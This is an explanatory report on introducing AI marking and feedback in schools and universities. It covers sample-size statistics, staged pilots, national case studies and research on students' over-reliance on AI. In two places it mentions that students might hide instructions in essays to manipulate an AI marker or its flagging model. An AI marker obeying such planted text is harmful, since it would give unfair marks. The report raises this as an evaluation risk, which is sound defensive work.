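The random sample can help keep markers in practice. If ten people share 300 scripts, each marks 30, which takes seven and a half hours. New staff should take part too, or the number of practised markers will fall whenever somebody retires. Naomi Winstone of the University of Surrey warns in Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI* that universities could lose the craft of feedback. Nobody has measured how quickly that might happen, so it would be rash to let contracts with experienced markers lapse in the first year.

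### What a clean sample shows

A sample with no serious errors doesn't prove that the AI makes none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random scripts are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the 95 per cent upper bound, which here is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean scripts, the bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. As a check, if 1 per cent of marks were seriously wrong, the chance of drawing 300 clean scripts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent.

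A strict gate also rejects many good tools. The last column below shows how often an AI marker that makes one serious error in every 200 scripts would pass.

| Random scripts, all clean | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance that this AI marker passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Under 1% |

If one serious error appears in the 300 scripts, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. The department would need about 475 scripts with only one error to support a rate below 1 per cent. It has to choose between "none in 300" and "at most one in 475" before it starts. If it reads the extra 175 only when the first 300 contain an error, the 95 per cent figure no longer holds, because the AI has had a second chance to pass.

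The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 40 per cent, 300 apparently clean scripts support an upper bound of 2.5 per cent on the true rate of serious errors, not 1 per cent. The scripts must be selected at random from all the work the AI will mark, because 300 answers to one easy question are weak evidence of how well it marks the rest of the exam. The bound is much weaker for small groups. If 30 of the scripts come from students writing in a second language, the bound for those students is about 10 per cent.

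Whether an error rate of 1 per cent is good enough depends on the number of students and what the marks are used for. In an exam with 5,000 candidates, it would mean 50 seriously wrong marks. That may be tolerable in a weekly quiz, but not in a medical licensing exam.

### How the starting point skews the results

Starting with low stakes protects students, but they may behave differently when marks count. They have little reason to pad a practice essay or hide instructions to the AI in it, and they have no official mark to appeal. An AI marker may therefore look safer in formative use than it would be in an exam. Low-stakes work should still come first, because otherwise the department would discover these problems on students' real grades. To reduce the bias, the department can have the AI shadow-mark higher-stakes work, without counting its marks, while using it only for lower-stakes work.

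Results from the easiest subject may not apply anywhere else. Even within physics, AI ranked answers to short questions well but could barely rank essays. A university that finds few errors in mathematics has learned little about how well AI marks history. Each type of task needs its own gate, and the shadow marking should include at least one hard subject from the beginning.

*Starting with volunteers* can bias the results in either direction. Volunteers probably write better instructions and tolerate more faults, so the tool may seem quicker and more popular than it would be across the department. But they may also be worse at catching errors. In the Greek experiment, teachers who felt confident with technology deferred more to harsh AI grades. The department could shadow-mark a random selection of everybody's scripts and report the results for volunteers separately. This would require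 very little from reluctant colleagues.

Students who volunteer can skew a pilot as well. If 60 of 200 students opt in, and most of them are confident writers, the pilot won't show how the AI treats weaker work. The department can at least compare the human marks of students who opted in with those of students who didn't.

### Switching departments in random order

A university that introduces AI everywhere at once can't separate its effect from the effects of other changes that year. In a *stepped-wedge trial*, every department eventually gets the tool, in random order. For example, four departments could switch one at a time across five marking periods, with none using the tool in the first period and all using it in the last.

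In this invented example, the figures are minutes per script, and bold type shows the periods when a department uses AI. Marking gets one minute faster in every period for an unrelated reason, such as staff getting used to a shorter feedback form. The AI saves another two minutes per script.

| Order of switching | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20 | **17** | **16** | **15** | **14** |
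| Biology | 20 | 19 | **16** | **15** | **14** |
| Law | 20 | 19 | 18 | **15** | **14** |
| Physics | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | **14** |

In periods 2, 3 and 4, some departments have the tool and others don't, and the gap between them is always two minutes. Two other comparisons overstate the time AI saves because they include the ordinary improvement. History would get three minutes by comparing its first two periods, and comparing the average of all the bold figures (15) with the average of the others (19) would give four.

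Real departments don't start at the same speed, so analysts estimate the effect with a model such as:

minutes = department + period + effect × AI + chance variation

*AI* is 1 when the department uses the tool and 0 when it doesn't. The *department* term allows for lasting differences between departments, such as longer scripts in law, and the *period* term allows for changes that affect every department. The estimated *effect* is the difference in the outcome with and without the tool, after allowing for both. The same model works for other outcomes, such as the share of marks that a panel finds seriously wrong. The panel would need to re-mark a random sample from every department in every period, without knowing which marks involved AI. With 30 scripts in each sample, the total would be 600.

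The design can't separate the tool's effect from an event that hits one department just as it switches, such as a strict new head of marking arriving. The comparison also becomes less clear if lecturers still waiting for the tool use a chatbot privately. Four departments can switch in only 24 possible orders, so even if the actual order fitted the data best, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of that happening by luck. A small trial can show a large saving in time, but it will probably miss a modest change in errors.

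A department should join only after its own shadow marking has gone well. It must also be free to stop if its stop rule applies, even though stopping spoils the design.

### When the model changes halfway through

A stage gate applies to one version of the AI, used with one set of instructions. Suppose a department reviews 200 scripts from one version, all clean, and then the supplier updates the AI. The department reviews 100 scripts from the new version, and these are also clean. It can't combine the two samples to claim an error rate below 1 per cent. The upper bound is 1.5 per cent for the old version and 3 per cent for the new one.

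If the model changes partway through a batch, one version (or a person) should mark the whole batch. Otherwise, two students in the same class could get different marks for equally good work. Before the next batch, the department runs the new version on its fixed set of old scripts.

If the marks stay within limits agreed beforehand, the department can stay at the same stage, with a larger sample for one round. If they don't, the new version goes back to shadow marking while people decide the marks. The switch between two OpenAI models that changed average marks by nearly five would clearly justify going back.

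An update in the middle of a stepped-wedge trial is harder to deal with. It affects only the departments already using AI, so its effect is easy to confuse with staff getting better at using the tool. The simplest precaution is a contract that keeps the version fixed for the whole trial. If that isn't possible, analysts should record the date of the update and estimate the effects before and after it separately, though with only four departments, these estimates will be rough.

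### Telling students and asking for their agreement

Students may well object to the plan. Dickinson writes in Wonkhe that students, when asked, tend to be vehemently opposed to letting academics use AI in marking. Jisc's *The Value of Student Consent* (2026) reports that students in its pilot worried about fairness, trust, and whether AI might replace their teachers or shrink the job market they hoped to enter, concerns that a privacy notice doesn't address.

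The legal basis for processing students' work is separate from whether students are given a choice. Jisc's participants disagreed about whether consent was a valid legal basis, but some offered an opt-in or opt-out anyway because they thought it would build trust. They found the extra administration manageable if they planned ahead.

Students have a real choice only if the alternative is equally good. A student who opts out should get human feedback or a human mark by the same date as everyone else, and her marker shouldn't hold the choice against her. This is easy to arrange during shadow marking but harder in wider use, because every student who opts out adds to the work AI was supposed to remove. Jisc leaves open whether consent can work once AI becomes standard practice. If a department can no longer offer the choice, it should say so before students enrol on the course.

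Before each stage, students need to know:

- which pieces of work the AI will process, and what it will do with them
- who decides the mark, and whether that person reads the whole script
- where their work goes, and whether the supplier can train models on it
- how to opt out, query a comment or challenge a mark
- when the stage ends, and where the department will publish the results.

Jisc found that students responded best when they heard this from their own educators. Several institutions also held student panels or open meetings, which in many cases led them to change their plans. A department should therefore consult students while it can still move a stage gate or drop a type of assessment.

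### Published guidance on staging

UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, sets conditions for using AI but not an order in which to introduce it. UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* reports that UNESCO tells educational institutions to validate AI tools, calls for mandatory protection of data privacy, and suggests considering a minimum age of 13 for classroom use. A school could meet these conditions before shadow marking and still not know when to move from using AI for feedback to using it for marks.

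Jisc puts formative work before summative. Its *AI maturity toolkit for tertiary education* (2026) also sets out five stages: "approaching and understanding", experimenting, operational, embedded, and "optimised or transformed". These stages describe a whole institution, and Jisc places most British colleges and universities between operational and embedded. The model does not assess whether a particular AI marker works, and a university with excellent policies could still buy a bad one.

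The Education Endowment Foundation's guide, by Sharples and colleagues, covers any change in a school and isn't specifically about AI. It has four phases: explore, prepare, deliver and sustain. Schools identify a need, choose an approach backed by evidence, perhaps pilot it if it is complex, and monitor whether staff use it as intended. The guide says that complex changes across a whole school can take at least two years, and that results sometimes dip at first while staff learn new habits. A school that decides whether to continue after only the first month of use might therefore reject a tool that would have worked later in the year.

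Their advice to keep an approach's core components fixed is hard to follow with AI, because the supplier can change the most important component without asking the school. They also want monitoring to help staff improve, not to punish them. Stage gates can meet that aim if the school uses them to judge the tool and the checking arrangements, not to rank teachers by how many planted errors they caught.

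A department could combine the three sources by meeting UNESCO's conditions before it processes any student work, following the order of steps in Jisc's advice, and using the Education Endowment Foundation's guide to plan training and monitoring. It would still have to set its own error limits, because neither Jisc's advice nor the Foundation's guide gives a figure at which to stop.

### Is staging too slow?

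If a department spends two years on five stages, the model it first tested may no longer be available by the end. A newer one may be more accurate, so being cautious can also hurt students. They wait longer for feedback, and if the AI would have been fairer than tired human markers, some get worse marks in the meantime.

Most of the work doesn't depend on the model, so it is still useful after an update. This includes the baseline, the agreed marks on old scripts, the panel of experienced markers and the arrangements for students. A new version can mark 300 archived scripts that people have already marked in a day or so, and the department repeats a whole stage only if the results have changed too much. The department can also save time by shadow-marking exams in the same term as it tries AI feedback on drafts.

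Testing a new model on archived scripts can speed up only part of the checking, because it doesn't show whether lecturers will catch the model's mistakes, which may be rarer and more convincing than the old model's. It seems reasonable to stay a version or two behind the latest model for marks that decide a degree, while a few weeks of checking may be plenty for a tool that only tidies up a lecturer's own comments.

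### Pilots that become permanent

A pilot can also last for years because nobody ends it. The licence renews automatically, staff build their timetables around the tool, and the markers who could have replaced it find other work. By the time somebody asks whether the pilot succeeded, going back may be too expensive.

Pilots benefit from a fixed end date. The London School of Economics' *AI assisted marking and feedback* (2025) proposed principles for a single pilot year, 2025/26, followed by a review, and excluded dissertations on taught programmes. *Back to the Future* describes a month-long staff pilot at Falmouth University that ended with a decision to keep, explore or stop each use. That pilot covered staff members' own tasks, but the same three options would suit marking. "Explore" needs a limit, though, or it becomes another way to avoid deciding. One extension, with a stated question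 to answer, should be enough.

Access to the tool should end on the review date unless a named person or committee renews it in writing, with the results attached, because a date alone doesn't force anybody to act on the review. The people who ran the pilot should present the evidence but not make the decision, since they have invested the most in its success. Before the pilot begins, the department also needs to set aside money for a return to human marking, because it is unlikely to find any once the savings are in its budget.

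## What earlier introductions of AI in schools and exams show

New Zealand's exam authority introduced AI marking in roughly the order set out above, starting with shadow marking and then adding a human check. Texas switched all the written answers in its state tests to automated scoring. South Korea and Estonia introduced AI in classrooms on national timetables, and a school in Yorkshire has tried AI on mock exams.

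| | Before full use | What expansion depended on | Who checks the AI | Way back | What anyone measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, writing test | AI marked about 35,000 scripts, but human marks stood | Results at least as good as human marking | Markers, on about a third of scripts | Human marking, if enough markers remain | Agreement with human marks |
| Texas, state tests | A study using the previous year's answers | Nothing, as it covered all written answers | Scorers, on at least a quarter of answers | Rehiring thousands of scorers | Agreement with human scores |
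| South Korea, AI textbooks | Feedback that led the ministry to drop or delay subjects | A timetable | Teachers | Parliament removed their official status | Unclear |
| Estonia, AI Leap | About 900 students tried the app | A timetable, except for younger pupils | Teachers | Schools take part voluntarily | Use of the app, with learning results to follow |
| Wensleydale School, mock exams | Teachers marked alongside the AI | Unclear | Teachers | Teachers' own marks | Cost per answer |

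### New Zealand's writing test

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) runs literacy and numeracy tests that count towards the national school qualification, NCEA. NZQA uses AI text scoring only for the writing test, according to its *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau*. Simpler software marks multiple-choice and very short answers, and people still mark sections of the numeracy test. The teachers' union paper reported by the Otago Daily Times, however, describes AI as marking the reading, writing and maths tests.

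The writing test suits AI marking better than most essays do. Students write two short pieces, and markers score each from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure. The result is either "achieved" or "not achieved", and students who fail can try again.

After a small trial in May 2024, NZQA ran an AI marker on about 35,000 responses from that September's test. People had already marked the responses, and students received those marks. NZQA (2025) reports that the AI and the human markers agreed about 80 per cent of the time on whether a student had passed. For comparison, it cites 87 per cent agreement when people check the marking of end-of-year exams, and 75 per cent when moderators review schools' own assessments. Those figures come from different assessments, so they don't show how often two people would agree on this test.

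One of the pilot's targets was far too easy. According to NZQA, more than 90 per cent of the AI's scores had to be within one point of the human score, on a scale from 0 to 4. In a later round, human markers gave 92 per cent of the checked scripts for one question a 2, 3 or 4 for content (Dong and Darr, 2026, *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*). An AI that gave every student a 3 would therefore have met the target on that question.

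The human check was more demanding. In March 2025 NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, gave estimates for an expected 50,000 students in an email that NZQA later released. At 80 per cent agreement, the AI and a human marker would disagree about 10,000 of them. If people re-marked the 5,000 responses closest to the pass mark, agreement would rise only to 83 per cent, leaving 8,500 disagreements. Re-marking 20,000 would raise it to 93 per cent, leaving 3,500. Checking 40 per cent of the responses would therefore resolve about 65 per cent of the disagreements. That is more than a random check would resolve, but 7 per cent of students would still have a result that a human marker might have reversed.

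In May 2025, NZQA used a commercial AI system to mark the test for more than 55,000 students, and 43 experienced markers re-marked 20,128 responses without seeing the AI's scores. They covered responses near the pass mark and any that the system flagged as uncertain. Where the two marks differed, the human mark stood.

Students got their results 3.5 weeks earlier than the year before, which NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* attributes to other improvements as well as AI. NZQA spent less on markers but expected no overall savings in the short to medium term, because connecting the AI to its existing systems was expensive.

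### A new model and a smaller check

NZQA then replaced the commercial system with its own model, which it sensibly treated as a new tool. It ran the model on the September 2025 scripts without using its marks for results, and commissioned outside reviews before using it for live marking in May 2026. The first review, *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026), found that the model gave exactly the same score as human markers about 80 per cent of the time on scripts from May 2025, compared with 65 per cent for the commercial system in that round. The comparison slightly favours the new model because the reviewers merged the two lowest scores.

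The model did about as well when it went live. Dong and Darr found exact agreement of 79.6 per cent on individual scores, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. These figures come from scripts that NZQA picked for checking because they were difficult or close to the pass mark, so agreement on the rest may well be higher. But the selection could also miss high-confidence errors on scripts far from the pass mark. Dong and Darr suggest also checking a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts. Without one, NZQA's statement that its process is at least as accurate as human marking depends heavily on the 2024 pilot, which used a different model.

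The reviews also found problems that a single agreement figure would hide:

- The model barely separates content, language and structure. Its scores on these three have correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 with each other, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for human markers. That matters little for a pass, but it could mislead a student who wants to know what to work on.
- On one question in the September 2025 trial, the model widened the gap between students with the fewest and the most socio-economic barriers by 0.13 points out of 4. In May 2026 the largest such widening was 0.055.
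- NZQA had said that hidden instructions in a script couldn't affect the commercial system. The new one uses a large language model to flag odd scripts, and Dong and Darr warn that students might try to manipulate it.

The share of responses that human markers re-mark is shrinking, from 36 per cent in May 2025 to a planned 30 per cent or so in May 2026. Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could further reduce the number re-marked near the pass mark, or let markers review the AI's scores for those responses instead of marking them blind. The second option looks unwise, because the Greek teachers corrected little of a wrong grade once they had seen it.

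Going back to human marking would already be hard. The union paper puts the number of check markers at 100 in 2024 and 34 in 2026. NZQA's documents give 43 for the writing test in May 2025, which is consistent with such a fall, though the two sources may not count the same people. Those 43 marked about 470 responses each. At that rate, marking all 55,000 responses in the same time would take nearly 120 people.

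Returning to an older version of the AI isn't simple either. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026) considers the system well suited to its current use, but found no way to run a job with a previous version of the model and incomplete instructions for handling failures. If a new version proved faulty the week before results day, NZQA might have to improvise a response.

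### New Zealand's plans for 2028

In *Embracing AI in student assessments* (Klinkum, 2025), NZQA's chief executive promises to use AI more widely only where it proves as good as human performance or better. NZQA planned to test AI on past end-of-year exams first. The promise sets a condition for expanding use, but the condition is vague because "as good as" could refer to average agreement with human markers, errors near the pass mark or fairness between groups.

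The government's plans have made it harder to enforce a standard for AI marking. Newstalk ZB's *AI exam marking "not a black and white solution", professor warns* (2025) reports that Education Minister Erica Stanford expects AI to be able to do almost all assessments by 2028. Stanford also told RNZ (2025) that dropping the first level of NCEA probably wouldn't be possible without AI unless NZQA got a massive increase in resources. Yet Klinkum had written five months earlier that it was too early to say how widely AI could mark ordinary exams, and Dong and Darr say that each new subject would need its own redesign, training data and tests. If AI then failed its tests in a subject such as history, officials would have to choose between lowering the standard and delaying a national reform.

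NZQA is much more cautious about teachers' own use of AI. It says general tools may lack the testing and security of its own system, and official guidance tells teachers to avoid marking with them.

### Texas: a technical success that surprised the public

Texas redesigned its state tests, known as STAAR, to include six to seven times as many written answers. The San Antonio Report says the state expected full human scoring to cost $15 million to $20 million. The Texas Education Agency instead used an automated scoring engine, which The Texas Tribune (2024) says was trained on 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. The agency had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

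ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* explains that the Texas Education Agency first ran a proof-of-concept study of an automated scoring engine on answers from spring 2023, which people had scored in full. The agency then used the engine for essays in the December 2023 tests. The engine scores every answer, and the agency sends at least 25 per cent to people, whose scores replace the engine's. These include unusual answers and those the engine scores with low confidence.

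The dispute was partly about who had known of the change. The agency says it announced the change in September 2023. In reply to a letter of complaint from a state legislator, Gina Hinojosa, it also said it had told a committee about the plan in August 2022, according to the Dallas Express. But Texas Public Radio's *Most written responses on STAAR exams will be graded by a computer* (2024), published in February, credits the Dallas Morning News with first reporting the details. By then the engine had already scored real students' answers. Formal notice to officials evidently hadn't prepared parents and teachers, who were surprised in the same way as England's students in 2020.

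Some people also suspected that the engine scored more harshly than humans. School leaders in the San Antonio area planned to review answers that had received zero, and the Texas Education Agency offered districts extra information on certain December essays. Reviewing zeros is a good way to help individual students, but it doesn't test the engine well because it can't reveal scores that are too high.

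Texas later ran a better test, with the full random sample that New Zealand lacks. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that every question met its performance criteria on that sample. The engine did badly on the answers it had flagged as low-confidence, which is a good sign because it means the flags were sending difficult answers to people. But the agency was judging a system it had chosen itself, whereas New Zealand had an outside evaluator.

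### South Korea: official status lost within a year

South Korea planned to put AI-powered digital textbooks into schools nationwide from 2025. According to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025), the government responded to feedback before the launch by dropping Korean and home economics from the plan and delaying social studies and science until 2027. It set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers, and aimed to reach all of them by 2025.

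Despite the money for training, schools couldn't know about 50 days before the school year began what the textbooks would cost or whether they had to use them. The National Assembly had passed a bill to downgrade the textbooks to optional materials, but the government seemed likely to veto it. The Asia Business Daily's *50 Days Until School Starts... AI Textbooks 'Lost Their Way'* reports that subscription fees were undecided and that regional education offices were issuing inconsistent policies.

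The launch went ahead, and pupils in Daegu were using the textbooks in April. On 4 August 2025, under a new government, the National Assembly passed another bill that made them optional "education materials", as The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes bill to switch AI-driven textbooks into 'education materials'* (2025) reports. The law now limits textbooks to printed books and e-books. According to The Star's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025), the change removed both the legal and financial basis for using the AI versions in schools.

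So the policy could be reversed, but only with serious disruption. The change took effect from the following semester, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to Educational Materials as National Assembly Passes Bill* (2025) predicted confusion in schools that had already applied to use the textbooks. Developers had been threatening legal action over their losses since the first bill. The parliamentary vote also provides no evidence of whether pupils learned more or less with the textbooks. The law treated the maths and English textbooks the same way, even if the maths ones worked well and the English ones badly.

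### Estonia: wide coverage, modest use

Estonia's AI Leap, a programme for teaching with AI, began in September 2025 with students in grades 10 and 11. The state funds half of it and private companies fund the other half. Schools take part voluntarily. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports that Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that it had still reached 99 per cent of upper secondary schools in its first year.

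Estonia's national AI programme for schools tested its learning app, which runs on OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu, with about 900 students from October to December 2025, before giving every participating student access in late January. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes the programme as a national introduction "instead of standalone pilots". The students liked being asked questions rather than given answers. Their approval is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the app helped them learn.

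Oversight relies mainly on teachers and on the app's design. Euronews (2026) reports that teachers learn together in study circles, and that a long-term aim is to build critical thinking and prevent "lazy" use of AI. About 4,900 teachers were taking part by March 2026, compared with the 3,000 originally planned.

Students have been slower to take up the app. Apolitical, in a case study written with AI assistance, reports that 7,700 had activated accounts by March 2026 and that just under half of those used the app each week. Weekly users were therefore fewer than one in five of the 20,000 students in the programme. The app had been available for only about two months, so use may have risen since. Still, coverage of 99 per cent of schools is a poor guide to how much AI tutoring students get.

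Apolitical also says that learning outcomes were not yet known and that findings were due later in 2026. The expansion did not depend on those findings, as the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* had scheduled vocational schools and a new grade 10 for September 2026 from the start. Eurydice, a European education network, described that expansion in November. Kalda said, however, that the programme would not approach primary pupils until it had an impact study, because it doesn't expect children that young to have the necessary critical thinking skills yet.

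### Wensleydale School: more work at first

Wensleydale School in the Yorkshire Dales is one of a few schools in northern England to try AI marking on mock exams, where a wrong mark does limited harm. EdExec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*, based on BBC reporting, says the school learned of a company developing AI marking for essay subjects such as English, history, geography and business studies. The headteacher, Julia Polley, hopes AI marking will give faster, more detailed feedback and reduce the bias that can arise when teachers know their pupils.

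Teachers kept marking the papers themselves during the trial, so their workload rose for a time. Any such comparison needs human marks, so the extra work doesn't mean the trial failed, but a school should plan for those hours. EdExec doesn't report whether the teachers marked before seeing the AI's marks, which affects how reliable the comparison is.

Each long answer costs about 45p to process. If 120 pupils each wrote six long answers in four subjects, one round of mocks would cost about £1,300. That could be good value if it replaced many hours of marking, but during the trial the cost was in addition to those hours.

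### What the cases have in common

People kept a role in every case, but the evidence of what they did is much clearer in the three marking cases. In New Zealand and Texas, it is clear how many scripts people marked and whose mark counted. In Estonia and South Korea, the teacher was the main safeguard, but training budgets and study circles don't show how many wrong explanations teachers caught.

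Outsiders often brought the problems to light, including a newspaper and a legislator in Texas and parliament in South Korea. Much of the detail on New Zealand comes from reviewers NZQA hired and from documents it released after Official Information Act requests. NZQA deserves credit for publishing reviews that criticise its system. A department that keeps its trial results private would lose this kind of scrutiny.

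Timetables and budgets also create pressure to expand the use of AI without waiting for evidence. Texas needed a cheaper way to score more written answers, New Zealand based its reform on the assumption that AI marking will work, and Estonia set its expansion date before it had any results. Only New Zealand's rule on matching human performance and Estonia's rule for primary pupils make expansion depend on results.

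NZQA made the change to deliver results faster, so that students who failed would have longer to prepare for their next attempt. None of the published results, including the reviews of agreement between AI and human markers, measures whether more of these students then passed.

### Why they can't settle how fast to go

These cases can't show that New Zealand succeeded because it went slowly or that South Korea failed because it rushed, since nobody randomly assigned schools or regions to fast or slow adoption. New Zealand's AI marked short pieces of writing as pass or fail, and might have done just as well with a shorter pilot. South Korea's government changed in the middle of the programme, and the programme might have lost its official status even under a slower plan.

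The tools also differ too much for a fair comparison. An AI marker can give a wrong score that somebody later checks, while a textbook or tutor can fail because pupils never use it. The well-known cases are probably unrepresentative too, since a school is unlikely to appear in the news if it quietly dropped an AI marker after a month or used one without problems.

Estonia had the best chance to measure the effects of AI in schools, but 99 per cent of its upper secondary schools joined the programme in the first year, which left almost none for comparison. If a randomly chosen half had started in 2025 and the rest in 2026, researchers could have compared the two groups for a year. Primary schools haven't started yet, so Estonia could still use a lottery to decide which ones start first.

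## Whether reflection protects students from over-reliance

Estonia hopes its programme will prevent "lazy" use of AI. A common remedy for this over-reliance is *reflective practice*, which means examining one's own reasoning and use of a tool before, during or after a task. For example, a student might write down her own answer before opening a chatbot, or explain why she accepts the chatbot's answer. To find out whether this helps, researchers need to measure what students learned with an *unaided test*, which students take later without AI.

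### Better practice scores, worse exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known trial of what students learn when they practise with AI. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

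The researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. The control group used textbooks and notes, the second group used a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the third used a guarded tutor. The tutor ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints, not answers. It also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

| Average share of marks | Practice | Exam without AI |
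|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The figures for the AI groups are the control group's average plus each tool's estimated effect, as given in the paper's first version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Students with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group in practice but 17 per cent lower in the exam, a loss of about 5 points out of 100. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and prevented the exam loss, but its students' exam scores were not clearly different from those of students who used a textbook.

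Bastani and colleagues think the main cause of the loss was students using the plain chatbot as a crutch, rather than its wrong answers. The chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", but the loss was not clearly larger on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning.

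A later experiment supports this explanation, because its AI had the correct solution to every problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults a series of fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5 and some without. After 11 problems, the researchers removed the assistant. People who had used it solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout. The participants were paid online volunteers who lost nothing by answering incorrectly, so students facing an exam might behave differently.

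### Less planning and checking

Students normally plan a task, monitor their progress and evaluate the result. Psychologists call this *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking. According to *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026), students who delegate these steps to AI may also lose some of their motivation, because they are less involved in the work.

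*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from this habit of leaving the planning and checking to AI. It reports a randomised experiment in which students revised an essay with ChatGPT, a human expert, a set of writing tools or no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays most but didn't clearly gain more knowledge. They also devoted fewer steps to working out what the task required and judging their own work.

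"Laziness" is a slightly unfair word for this. The groups reported similar motivation afterwards, and skipping the checking is sensible if the only aim is a better essay and ChatGPT is already checking it. The experiment also covered only one task, so it can't show that students acquire a lasting habit.

### An experiment in which AI improved learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026) got a much more favourable result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They chose at random which students could use AI. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a new essay, again without AI.

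Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than students without it, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although this lead narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their unaided essays were also somewhat better. Part of the immediate gain may not be learning, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the immediate test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules in the test a week later.

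Students with AI spent more of their time reading and searching and less of it writing. Their total study time didn't change, which is probably the main limit on what we can conclude, because a student at home can use AI to finish in ten minutes and then do something else. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform, finds that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The study lacked random assignment, so it is weaker evidence about the cause, but it covers the situation the Middlebury experiment excluded.

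### Why a better essay or practice score doesn't show learning

A score on AI-assisted work measures what the student and the AI produced together. A student who would get 55 for an essay on her own might get 68 with a chatbot. She would get the same 68 whether the extra 13 marks came from an argument that the chatbot explained to her and that she can now use in an exam, or from two paragraphs she pasted in and barely read.

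Two more experiments help show that scores earned with AI assistance reveal little about what students learn. Chen (2025) tested an AI tutor with 148 students and found better homework but no significant difference in exam scores. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that analysed 55 computer science students. Those with ChatGPT did better on the programming problems but remembered less 48 hours later.

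| Students with AI compared with students without | Assisted work | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish maths, plain chatbot | Better | Worse |
| Turkish maths, guarded tutor | Better | No clear difference |
| Programming problems | Better | Worse |
| Essay revision | Better | No clear difference |
| Homework with an AI tutor | Better | No clear difference |
| Learning a new topic at Middlebury | Better | Better |

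The assisted work improved every time. A teacher who knew only that would have no way to predict the result of the unaided test.

These examples make AI look worse than the wider evidence does. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised experiments that compared students with and without AI on unaided tests. On average, the students with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. The average doesn't describe any particular tool, because some were ordinary chatbots and others had special instructions or came with teaching. But it does mean a school shouldn't assume students will learn less whenever they use AI.

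### Cognitive forcing, before chatbots

Much of the thinking about reflection and AI comes from research on adults making decisions. *Cognitive forcing* means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In the first, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their decision. In the second, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

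The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only the AI's suggestion and an explanation followed it in 64 per cent of cases. With cognitive forcing, this fell to 48 per cent.

People did better with cognitive forcing than with simple explanations, but people without AI still did much better on the same questions. They picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent with cognitive forcing and 8 per cent with simple explanations.

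People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the dislike wasn't strong. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, they rated cognitive forcing 3.62 out of 5 on average and the simple explanations 3.78, a difference that could easily be chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex.

Cognitive forcing was also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct decisions rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait, but only from 3 to 6 per cent among the rest. On the simpler measure of whether they chose the right ingredient to replace, both groups improved by about 20 points. So the difference between the groups depends partly on how hard the task is.

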